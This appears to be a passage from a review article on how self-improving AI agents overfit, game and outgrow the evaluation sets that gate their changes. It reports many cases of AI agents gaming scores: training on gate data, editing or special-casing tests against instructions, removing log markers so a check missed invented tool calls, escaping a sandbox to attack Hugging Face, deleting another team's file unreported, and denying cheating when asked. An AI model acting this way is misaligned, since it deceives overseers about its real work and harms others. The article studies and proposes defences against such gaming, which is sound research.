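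The pass mark was easy to reach on some datasets. With a blank message, Bertran and colleagues' reproducers reached 91.1% accuracy on film reviews and 79.2% on census records. Both are within 5% of what explorers reached in the one-bit experiment described below (94.3% and 81.9%). If the explorers here finished at similar levels, reproducers might have passed all eight times on these two datasets without any message. The gene data is better evidence. Reproducers with a blank message reached only 61.8%, far below the 74.9% that explorers reached in the one-bit runs, but with a 32-token message they passed at all four checkpoints.

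The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental result. For messages of at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, Bertran and colleagues show that, with probability $1-\delta$, the reproduced model's gate score is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true rate. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, this gives about 20 points for 5,000 items. For 40 items it gives no guarantee at all. The formula treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, although the agents wrote in a narrow technical shorthand, so the true margin is probably far smaller.

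Under this formula, however, a short description prevents overfitting only if it is too short to record much about the set. The correct answers to 40 four-option questions amount to 80 bits, which could in principle fit into five tokens. A skill file is usually far longer than that, and the agent reads it while doing the tasks, so even a short skill can overfit a gate set of this size.

### One bit of feedback per model

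Bertran and colleagues also tested explorers that received only one bit of feedback after each model, showing whether it had beaten the best so far. This is the plain gate with verdicts only. On all eight datasets, these explorers' sealed-set results matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers that saw full scores.

Hiding the scores therefore did no harm here. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent was mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The finding may not extend to tuning that depends on small differences.

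One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far each score can be from the truth. The runs allowed 50 models and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh there are at most $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible histories of verdicts. Covering all of them, and using a more precise bound than Hoeffding's inequality, gives these margins for the final models on the five classification tasks:

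| Dataset | Gate set | Final accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 50,000 | 81.9% | ±1.2 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | ±2.0 points |
| Gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | ±2.1 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | ±1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | ±2.5 points |

Across all checkpoints, the margins ranged from 0.62 to 2.50 points, and the gaps between gate and sealed scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. The margins were narrow enough to confirm that the best models were better than the early ones.

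Even the deliberate voting attack, using 50 verdicts on 5,000 yes-or-no questions, would raise the score by only about three points. An honest agent had almost no opportunity to overfit with sets this large and so little feedback, so the small gaps are less surprising than they first seem. The same calculation with Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 53 points at the seventh improvement on 40 tasks, and about 23 on 200 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that large gate sets withstand this kind of reuse, but it provides very little evidence about the small sets that most skill-learning systems use.

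### When agents could train on the gate set

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same agents overfit. They put the gate examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace and told it to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". They also shrank the gate set on five datasets, for example from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10, from 25,000 to 500 on ImageNet, and from 20,000 records to 1,000 on the gene data. On two datasets, some labels were deliberately wrong, which rewards memorising them.

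At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the gate score was more than 10% better than the sealed score. The agents caused these gaps by training directly on the gate examples rather than through subtle adaptation. Some fine-tuned their models on the examples, some mixed them into the training data, and some eventually trained on nothing else.

Agents also trained on the gate examples in three datasets that kept their full gate sets and correct labels, so a small gate set was not necessary for this behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the access or the instruction mattered more, because agents always had both. The history of image benchmarks suggests that access alone need not ruin a benchmark. Anyone could get the test images and labels that researchers used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and scientific norms seem to have kept most people from training on them.

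The short-message test, this time with messages of 128 tokens, detected all 38 of these checkpoints and raised false alarms at six of the other 64. The perfect detection rate partly follows from the design, however. If an explorer's model scores 90% on the gate set and 75% on the sealed set, a reproducer that copies only the part of the strategy that generalises should score about 75% on both. The explorer's gate score is then 20% higher than the reproducer's, far over the 5% limit. The test would miss milder overfitting, such as a gate score of 78% from a model whose true accuracy is 75%, because the difference is only 4%.

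The test is still useful for finding candidates that depend on copied data, and it doesn't use up any sealed tasks. But it hasn't been tried on the cases in between, such as an optimiser that reads about failed gate tasks and writes advice for them but never trains on them. Many agents improve their prompts in a way that is closer to this.

### Optimistic scores on sets of 36 to 98 tasks

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) studied gate sets closer to the usual size. It asked five leading models to improve another agent's harness on four benchmarks. Each model could inspect individual results on 17 to 49 development tasks, but saw only the mean score on a gate set of 36 to 98 tasks. It then submitted one harness for a sealed test.

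Of the 162 runs with a gate score, 115 had a sealed score below the best gate score seen during the search. If both sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, we would expect about 81. Ursekar and colleagues say they can't tell whether selection or a difference between the sets caused the excess. With only four benchmarks, one gate set that happened to be easy could affect dozens of runs. Comparing the starting harness's scores on both sets would help distinguish the two causes, because a difference in difficulty should show up there too.

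If selection was responsible, the optimiser's curse probably contributed more than long adaptation to the set. The median optimiser requested only eight of a possible 200 evaluations in a run, counting both development and gate tasks. On 36 tasks, a single score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest of even three or four scores can easily be too optimistic.

Despite these inflated scores, Claude Opus 5, working through a simple coding harness, raised the sealed score on OfficeQA from 34% to about 78% on average. The starting harness was deliberately basic, which left room for improvements much larger than the noise.

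The same improvements shrank more when Ursekar and colleagues changed the model inside the harness. On OfficeQA, those Opus 5 harnesses closed 67% of the gap to a perfect score with the model used during the search, but 17% and 46% with two other models. Scores on the sealed tasks couldn't have shown this, because the researchers ran those tasks with the original model. Part of what the optimiser had learned held up on new tasks but was specific to that model.

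*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a wider comparison but is harder to interpret. It ran six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. Each agent's average gap between gate and sealed improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. The average sealed improvements were between 0.132 and 0.193, so the gaps were 13% to 30% as large as those improvements.

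Zou and colleagues report the absolute gap between gate and sealed scores. A sealed score above the gate score counts the same as one below it, so ordinary noise raises the average gap, and we can't tell from it how much the gate scores were inflated. Larger gaps also did not go with worse final results. Autoresearch, one of the two best agents, used the plain gate and improved by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.193 for the leading agent. It evidently still made plenty of real progress over a hundred rounds of plain gating.

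### A validation error close to zero

The clearest case of a search fitting a small set comes from *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a project to measure, rather than improve, agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. To avoid running every task in a benchmark, the researchers looked for a small subset on which each model's score would be close to its score on the full benchmark. For OSWorld, they chose 50 of 295 tasks.

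They also ran an automated search for better ways to choose the tasks. During the search, the error on the validation models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. But the resulting method was no better than the original on a model that the search had not used, where the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00.

In this case, each held-out item was a whole model, and Aggarwal and colleagues had only nine model configurations for their OSWorld selection and seven for the one on a newer version of the benchmark. Errors measured on so few models are noisy. Their main method's average error on left-out models was 2.16 points with 50 OSWorld tasks, but 4.36 with 49 and 4.21 with 51. Adding or removing one task should hardly matter, so chance alone can change the error by about two points. A search that tries many methods will find some that score well partly by chance.

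The search raised the unseen model's error by only 0.1 points, but the validation result was misleading. Anyone who relied on it would have adopted a new method for no benefit and believed that it was nearly exact. This outcome may be common when a loop overfits. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of experiments in which software tuned a model's settings. They found that overfitting from this tuning was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

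### Repeated optimisation on Terminal-Bench

Self-improving agents usually go through more than one round of optimisation. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested what happens when new tasks arrive and the same optimiser runs again in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* They compared three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt. Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the harness. RELAI-VCL could edit either, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent had already solved.

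Each optimiser first had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks, tested the improved agents, and gave each optimiser another 200 attempts on all 22. There was no separate gate set, so the optimisers worked directly on the tasks that measured their progress. Every test used two attempts per task, which makes it possible to turn the published percentages back into counts:

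| Agent | 12 tasks used in round 1 | 10 new tasks | All 22, after round 1 | All 22, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 | not optimised |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that GEPA overfitted the first 12 tasks. Their best evidence is the prompt, which grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. Much of the new text consisted of lessons for particular named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson specified where to put a web page so that a check would stop returning an error. Such advice can help with the task it came from but does little for other tasks.

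The experiment shows that GEPA wrote down task-specific answers, but the scores are much weaker evidence that those answers made the agent worse at other things. After the first round, GEPA's agent had one fewer success than the starting agent out of 44 attempts. On the new tasks alone, it had three fewer out of 20, which could easily be luck.

The paper's claims for RELAI-VCL also need some caution. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, which makes it. Meta Harness did slightly better on the new tasks, with 14 successes against RELAI-VCL's 13, yet they describe RELAI-VCL as the only optimiser whose improvements carried over to unseen tasks. They suggest that rejecting regressions may also filter out narrow shortcuts. That may be so, but Meta Harness had no such rule and its changes carried over just as well. Its first-round edit was a general repair to how the harness detects finished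 commands and handles malformed requests, whereas GEPA could only edit the prompt. The kind of edit may therefore matter more than the rule against regressions.

RELAI-VCL's changes included a step in which the agent looks for the files that will check its work. This step is general within Terminal-Bench, since it could help on any task where the agent can reach such files. It would be of little use to someone whose work has no checking script, but testing on ten more tasks from the same benchmark can't reveal this limitation.

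Meta Harness lost four successes in the second round. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi report that every new version it produced scored worse than the one it already had. An ordinary gate would therefore have kept the earlier agent, but the final agent was one of the new versions.

### When to expect overfitting

Overfitting depends on both the size of the set and the detail of the feedback. In the one-bit experiment, 50 verdicts with at most seven improvements could give the explorer about 24 bits of information, which is negligible for a set of 5,000 items but substantial for one of 40. The MIPROv2 experiment described earlier isolates the effect of size better than any of these studies because it kept the proposals the same. Its smaller set overstated the gain far more than its larger one.

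Giving agents access to individual tasks is more dangerous than giving them repeated scores. All of the most severe cases in Bertran and colleagues' experiment depended on access to tasks, and so did GEPA's named lessons. A large set gives little protection if an agent can train on all of it. Instructions probably matter too, but nobody in these studies gave agents the gate examples with a neutral instruction, so it is unclear how many would have trained on them without encouragement.

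Overfitting also becomes more likely as real improvements run out. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiments on GAIA, optimisers starting from a harness that solved nothing closed an average of 31% of the gap to a perfect score. Those starting from a working research agent, which already scored 59.6%, closed only 2.3%, and five of the 15 combinations of model and coding harness ended with a worse average than they began with. Some of those losses are small enough to be noise. But when most candidates are about as good as the incumbent, more promotions are due to luck, so a gate that worked well early in a run can become unreliable later, even if its tasks and rule stay the same.

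## How can a candidate pass the gate without the intended behaviour?

A score can be too high because of luck, or because the candidate earned it in a way the test's designers didn't intend. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, mostly building on the versions with the best benchmark scores. In one run, the best score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains the seven-point gap between the final scores. In another run, a version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the records that the scoring relied on, without repairing the fault that the researchers wanted it to fix.

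This second way of raising a score is *gaming*, because the agent doesn't gain the behaviour that the designers wanted to measure. Scores inflated by luck tend to fall on a new sample of tasks, but gamed scores often don't, because the fault in the scoring program is still there. In that case, a larger gate set or a stricter significance test doesn't help. SkillOpt's rule about writing finished values into spreadsheet cells is a mild example, since every new task with the same checking program would reward it again.

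### Answers and cues stored in the candidate

A skill, prompt or program can contain the answers to particular tasks, or cues for recognising a task and giving the response its checker accepts. Suppose a skill file recorded the correct results for eight of the 18 gate tasks that the spreadsheet incumbent fails. The agent would go from passing 22 of the 40 tasks to passing 30, with no regressions, and the paired test would give $p = 1/256$. Real improvements usually cause some regressions, so copied answers can easily get a lower p-value than real improvements do.

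A sealed set exposes this kind of gaming, because the stored answers are useless there. Designers can also keep the answers away from the optimiser. GEPA could write its lessons for named tasks only because it had full access to those tasks. In *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reorganises the files and tools that another agent works with, so that the other agent's work costs less. If the coding agent knew the answers to its training tasks, it could write them into the files. Li and colleagues therefore give it the tasks without the programs that check them, supply new tasks in each round, and use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. On 200 unseen office tasks, where stored training answers could hardly have helped, the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 2.3% to 16.7%, and the cost fell by 73%.

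Agents can also find answers that nobody gave them. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real setting. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) describes the attack as a search for answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

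Much less dramatic gaming turned up when Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published machine learning models for scientific problems. In a pilot study, each agent received a paper with its original code and data, and a measure to improve. On five of the 12 tasks, the researchers found severe gaming of one or more kinds:

- Agents wrote final outputs directly into a program or copied predictions from earlier runs.
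- They used information from the test set to choose models or settings.
- They changed the evaluation script, invented their own test procedure, or claimed that the official measure was wrong.
- They tested a model on a favourable part of the test set and reported that score as the main result.

Zhong, Li and colleagues point out that none of this requires bad intent. Published research code often lacks a clear definition of the metric, a fixed data split or a complete test script. An agent told to raise its score then has to fill these gaps itself, and can do so in its own favour.

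### Weak checks, and scores a candidate can influence

A checking program accepts anything that meets its conditions, including solutions its author never thought of. It is hard to measure how often agents exploit this, because a pass usually doesn't show how the agent got it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the written instructions in any conflict, so they could pass only by violating them, and their pass rate was their cheating rate.

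Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong expected result and one with tests that required different results for the same input. For tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software projects, the researchers removed any altered task that the original correct solution or the unchanged program could pass. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the remaining tasks with one wrong result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated on about half of the contradictory ones.

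Some agents edited the tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the output it required, counted earlier calls so that it could return a different output for the same input, or changed how two values are compared for equality. On the contradictory tasks, editing tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of cases.

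These rates overstate how often the same models would cheat in ordinary work, where they can succeed honestly. But a gate set may contain tasks that are nearly impossible for the agent. A candidate can beat the incumbent's score only by passing tasks the incumbent fails. Some of those may be too hard for the candidate or have faulty tests, so gaming may be the only way to pass them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score came from evidence that the candidate controlled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes invented tool use when its context became very long. It would write that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 150 rounds to find a version of the agent that didn't do this, scoring each version on three tasks. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool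 use. Once it had achieved that, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The best version that did not game the score reached 1.67 out of 2. Another version reached 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the check could no longer detect imitated calls.

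Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent this case because the agent still wrote the log that the code checked. The agent may not have planned to game the check. The published change replaces the markers with a tidier record of the same information, which could pass for routine cleanup. Selection based only on scores would favour the change whether or not the agent planned it.

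### Publishing the best of many variants

People can game a test without changing its tasks or its scoring program. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it studied.

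The ratings are calculated as if the published results were an unbiased sample, but leaving out the weak results biases it. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, a lead that normally means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also submitted private variants to the real site and found that a few were enough for a large gain, even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

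LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It cites two scores for the same model, 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, and says that the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. If ±27 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and luck would add about 21 points to the best score among ten identical models. A gain of 100 points would require noisier scores or variants that differ in how much voters like them. LMArena also says that any company may test as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. This partly answers the charge of favouritism, but a best-of-ten score would still be inaccurate even if every company had equal access.

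Meta's Llama 4 shows what can happen when the variants really differ. In April 2025, an experimental version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it as experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model. The released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favoured. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said the experimental version appeared to be optimised for human approval. A new round of votes would not have exposed this, since voters would probably have liked the same style again.

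The site, now called Arena, has since made its rules stricter. Its policy, updated on 30 April 2026, requires a company that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. The model must be publicly available within two weeks of the score's publication. If it isn't, or if the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. These rules address the Llama 4 problem, but they don't by themselves remove the advantage of testing ten variants and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

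The same advantage arises when a team runs a self-improving loop ten times and reports only the best run, unless it scores the chosen version again on sealed tasks.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing regular measurements of gaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. With the further rates that Faisal and Eastmoney report, the results for six of the 20 models are:

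| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

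The rates measure how readily an agent cheats when a task makes it possible, not how much of a model's other benchmark scores comes from cheating. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same rate as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the five repeats amount to 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate corresponds to cheating in a single run. The order of the best few models could easily change if the test were run again, but luck can't explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%.

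Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Longer tasks may make gaming more common. GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time on short programming problems with one wrong test result, compared with 76% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. Automated monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench, compared with 86% to 89% on the short problems. But the agents had more tools for the SWE-bench tasks and had to work across many files, so length is only one possible explanation. A cleaner experiment would use similar tasks of different lengths and compare the visible score with results on checks the agent can't see.

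High visible scores can still reflect real ability. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agent they had developed on SWE-bench on the other coding benchmark, it scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Tricks specific to SWE-bench's scoring would not have helped there. The agent developed on the other benchmark showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

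### How a gate spreads an exploit

Because a gate selects by score, gaming can be much more common among promoted changes than among proposals. Suppose an optimiser proposes 1,000 changes, of which ten exploit a scoring fault and always pass, 100 bring a real five-point gain, and 890 have no effect. The gate tests each one against the same incumbent on 40 tasks. At the pass rates calculated earlier for the paired test, about nine of the real improvements and 18 of the changes with no effect would pass. The ten exploits would then make up about 27% of promotions, although they were only 1% of proposals.

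Under the plain rule, exploits would make up only about 2% of promotions, because many more non-exploit edits would pass. A strict test protects well against edits that pass by luck, but it favours edits that, like a good exploit, produce large gains without regressions.

Even agents that rarely cheat will do so eventually if they make enough attempts. If 0.8% of candidates contained an exploit, a run of 50 would have a 33% chance of including at least one. At 4.1%, the chance would be 88%. Gray Swan measured runs of tasks, not candidates for a gate, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a rare event becomes likely.

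A promoted exploit can also be hard to replace. If it earns a perfect score and the gate requires each new candidate to score strictly higher, the gate will reject every later candidate, including real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of working versions instead of a single incumbent, but it tends to choose high scorers as parents for new versions, so a version with a gamed score can still produce descendants. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, this kind of loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

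Agents may also pick up an exploit by reading about it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

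Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% of agents cheated, but this figure is hard to interpret because about a third cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Copying rejected cheats matters for systems like SkillOpt, whose optimiser reads a list of rejected edits and could pick up an exploit that the gate had caught. Vaid studied teammates rather than successive versions of one agent, so the effect in a self-improving loop could be larger or smaller.

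### Scoring that selects against gaming

The same selection can work against gaming if exploits usually fail. A candidate that puts its effort into exploits will then solve fewer tasks than an honest one, and the gate will reject it. This only works if the candidate can't tamper with the scoring.

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and blocked Claude Opus 4.1's most common method of cheating, but agents could still write special cases for particular tests. A gate can avoid some of this trade-off by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and scoring it on another.

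Feedback and instructions also affected how often models cheated. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. When agents could instead stop and flag a task for a human, the cheating rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. On the short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording alone cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. If a gate gives no credit for correctly reporting a broken task, models have less reason to report it honestly.

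After their pilot, Zhong, Li and colleagues repaired the code and data splits by hand and gave the working agent only training and validation data. A separate agent then scored its work on sealed test data, and a third audited the records for gaming. Across 25 tasks and four agents, the auditors flagged no runs. Under this stricter scoring, the agents still improved on the best published result for all 20 benchmarks.

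These changes were all made at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The clean audits also depend on what the auditors can recognise. The auditors flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot, and those based on different models agreed with one another, but neither result shows how often they would miss a new kind of cheating. Human reviewers have the same limitation. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, NIST's AI evaluation centre, advises evaluators to search for cheating proactively.

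Legitimate optimisation can come close to gaming. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the error on a task about electrical power networks by 64.4%, partly by adding a version of the benchmark's own error measure to the model's training objective. It broke no rule, because it did this on training data and the improvement held on sealed data. The trained model is better if the measure captures what engineers need, but it may have become worse in any respect the measure leaves out, without any effect on the score.

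Varying the tasks and their checkers also limits how much a single exploit can raise the score. An exploit that works on all 40 gate tasks can produce a perfect score, but one that works on only four can add at most ten points, and the candidate still has to solve the other 36 honestly. However, all the checkers may share a weakness, such as relying on a log that the candidate writes itself.

Designers can also plant detectable exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to command-line tasks, so that a program can record whenever an agent uses one. A gate could count each use as a loss or reject the candidate. This would select against agents that use the planted exploits, but an agent that recognises them as a test might avoid them and still cheat elsewhere.

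## Why do fixed benchmark sets go out of date?

A gate set can lose its value even if nobody overfits to it or games it, because its tasks stay the same while models, their training data and users' needs change. This *staleness* has four causes: tasks and answers get into training data, systems solve nearly everything, faulty tasks make up more of the remaining failures, and real use becomes less like the tasks in the set. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, keeping tasks secret can prevent leaks but doesn't repair a faulty checker.

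The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. Some hidden tests must change from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to show that the fix broke nothing else. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and selected 500. Announcements of new models routinely included the score. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to leaked answers and faulty tests.

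### Answers in the training data

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the official solutions and had it prompt each model for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Gemini reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from the task's ID alone. This shows that all three had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

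*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much models recall by showing them each task's ID and parts of its description, but none of the code. Every model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and details of the actual fix or tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of recall, because the 65% figure includes naming the right file, which a model could sometimes guess.

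They also disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, rearranging and rewriting some code, and rewording the bug reports, while leaving the bugs in place. Scores on the full set fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models, mostly because of the renaming. A fourth model lost 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% on 110 tasks newer than the model, both with and without the disguise, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. But that score represents only 19 solved tasks. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, a drop small enough to be masked by chance variation.

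Some of the lost performance probably also reflected real ability. A model's knowledge of Django, a popular web framework, is useful to programmers who work on it but won't help with a company's private code.

Developers usually look for leaked items by searching the training data for matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports such a scan, in which at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched, but notes that it misses paraphrases and translations. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scans miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found duplicates for 76% of the tasks in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every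 task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Many MBPP exercises, such as flattening a nested list, are so ordinary that any large collection of code would probably contain them.

Spiesberger and colleagues added reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, to the training data of three models. The 10,000 training examples included four versions of each of these items. Accuracy on the other half was 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than in models trained without the duplicates. Scores on a sealed set can therefore be inflated even if none of its tasks leaked, as long as similar tasks from the same source did.

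It is uncertain how large this effect is in practice. The rate of four in 10,000 came from MBPP, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the 11.4-point gap appeared because the comparison model got worse late in training. Models may also learn skills from duplicates that help them on other tests. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

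Leaks may not affect a gate's decisions when the candidate and incumbent use the same model, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores do not necessarily change a leaderboard's order. The comparison is less fair when the candidate uses a newer or larger model. A newer model may have trained on tasks that were not in the incumbent's training data. A larger model may gain more from the same leak, as in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. A skill edit could also exploit a leak by telling the agent to recall how a project's maintainers fixed the bug.

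The remedy is to use private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training data was collected. But a new task may still repeat an old one in different words.

### Faulty tasks among the last failures

A few faulty tasks hardly matter while an agent fails many sound ones, but they matter more as it improves. Suppose the checkers for two of the 40 spreadsheet tasks reject correct answers. These two tasks make up a tenth of the agent's failures when it fails 20 tasks, and half when it fails only four. An optimiser that works from failures may then devote half its effort to them.

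OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

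In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses a different function name fails.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But OpenAI counted 31 cases in which GPT-5.2 solved a task that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Faulty tasks can therefore reward models for having seen the solution, which contains the missing detail.

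OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it went out of date even faster. The best result on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with researchers judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

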